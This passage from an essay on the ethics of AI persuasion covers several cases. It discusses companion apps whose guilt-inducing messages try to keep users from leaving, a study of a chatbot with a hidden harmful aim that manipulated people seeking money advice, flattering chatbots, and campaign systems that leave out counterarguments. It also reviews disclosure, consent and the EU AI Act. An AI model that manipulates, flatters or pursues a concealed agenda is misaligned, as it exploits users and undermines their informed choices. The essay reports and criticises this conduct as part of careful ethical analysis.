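Renzo and Noggle can both object that the guilt has no basis. If Jessie doesn't need anyone, a user who stays because she thinks Jessie needs her is mistaken about her reasons to stay. Gibert could appeal to a right not to be misled, or perhaps to a right to end a conversation when one likes. The right to end a conversation explains why it seems worse to pester someone who is trying to leave than someone who is happy to keep talking. It also sounds less like a renamed right against manipulation than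 the right the daughter in California would need.

In the experiment, however, guilt doesn't seem to have kept people in the conversation. When researchers asked participants how they had felt, curiosity and anger explained some of the extra engagement, but guilt explained none. Among those who replied after a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Perhaps people would feel guiltier about leaving a companion they had talked to for months. But even if a message meant to induce guilt only makes people angry, and losing half a minute hardly harms them, it is still disrespectful because the company tried to use their guilt to keep them from leaving.

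### Telling people what is going on

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system would not answer most of the complaints. Ruth's objection did not depend on mistaking the campaign's system for a person, and people who use companion apps can know very well that Jessie is a program. Disclosure also doesn't seem to make much difference to how persuasive a system is. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

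Telling people about a system's goals and methods may do more to protect them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulating them. From then on, this group also saw labels on manipulative replies and could click on a reply to see the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. This group's beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than the other participants' beliefs did.

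The labels were accurate because the chatbot had to write down its tactic and incentive before each reply, and the researchers took the labels from these notes. They had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them agreed only moderately on the tactics in a set of 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Outside an experiment, only the people who run a manipulative system are likely to have such notes, and they have little reason to publish them.

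Suppose the campaign does tell Ruth the truth: "This system works for the Yes campaign. It picks the true argument that is most likely to persuade you, and it leaves out the arguments against." She is then in much the same position as a juror listening to a barrister. She no longer has any reason to think the system is telling her everything important, and she can look up what the other campaign says. If she can do that easily, she probably has no serious complaint left about the argument concerning her son.

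The message about her neighbours is different, because telling someone that a system exploits their fear of standing out doesn't give it permission to do so, just as the daughter's seeing through a guilt trip doesn't give her father permission. An app that displayed "We will now try to make you feel guilty" would still be trying to make its user feel guilty for no good reason. Disclosure answers the complaint that someone hid something, and it helps people resist, but they shouldn't have to resist a companion to go to bed.

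### Agreeing to be persuaded

Consent can do more than disclosure to keep persuasion from treating someone as a tool. Someone who keeps giving up on running might ask a chatbot to say whatever will get her out of the door each morning. If it chooses its words only for their effect, it does what she asked, as the hypnotist did for the smoker. She chose both the purpose and the method. It would be odd to limit the chatbot to arguments she would find convincing on reflection, when she came to it because those arguments don't get her out of bed.

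It is hard to say what someone has consented to. The people in these experiments agreed to take part in research, which is not the same as asking to have their politics changed. A person who downloads a companion app has agreed to have conversations, and perhaps emotional ones, but she hasn't agreed to let it keep her there once she wants to stop. Even if she accepted terms that mentioned "features to increase engagement", saying goodbye is a very clear way to withdraw consent.

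People can also like a result without having consented to it. The users in the study by Cheng and colleagues preferred the flattering chatbot, but they didn't ask it to take their side regardless of what they had done. Some might agree to that if asked. Someone who has had a terrible day, for example, may want comfort and know that's what she is getting. Her agreement would remove her own complaint, but not the complaint of a friend who is still waiting for her apology.

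Consent also has to come before the influence it is meant to permit. A system that can persuade people to donate to charity can presumably persuade some of them to let it keep persuading them. If the runner agreed to the chatbot's methods only after it had used them on her for a week, we would learn as little from her agreement as from the gratitude of a student whose teacher manipulated him into loving history.

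### What the rules prohibit

The best-known legal rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

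The part about informed decisions fits both the autonomy explanation of why manipulation is wrong and Noggle's account. The last condition adds a requirement of harm. Akbulut and colleagues read the Act and its voluntary code of practice as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The article would probably allow a companion app that delays people by half a minute, unless the delays added up to greater harm. It would probably also allow a system that used similar techniques to get patients to accept an operation that is good for them.

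The European rule doesn't capture the complaint that someone treated us as a tool, though legislators may still think manipulation without significant harm is unacceptable. A law that threatens companies with large fines needs conditions a court can check, and it may be sensible to leave minor wrongs to other laws or public criticism.

Researchers who test a system before its release have reasons to use a broader standard. Akbulut and colleagues note that they can't ethically cause participants significant harm to find out whether a system would cause it. But they can observe how the system tries to influence people, which is what the respect-based view is about.

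Developers' rules for their AI systems mostly concern this too. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. They may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but they may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This rule assumes something like the method reading, and an appeal can break it without harming anyone. "Accurate and relevant" matches two of the three conditions for an acceptable appeal to feeling. This standard rules out Jessie's plea but allows a frank description of a famine.

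The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included a different rule. The assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. The list of methods would cover the system that talks to Ruth, which conceals the argument about night shifts. But the main idea is that the user shouldn't serve the assistant's ends, which is closer to the purpose reading. In Ruth's case the agenda belongs to the campaign, so what a paying customer may tell the assistant to do depends on other rules.

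Anthropic's constitution also treats influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The argument about exhaust fumes easily passes the first test because it is accurate and relevant. To pass this disclosure test, the campaign would have to be willing to show Ruth the whole list with its predicted scores, including the minus 6 next to the argument about her sister.
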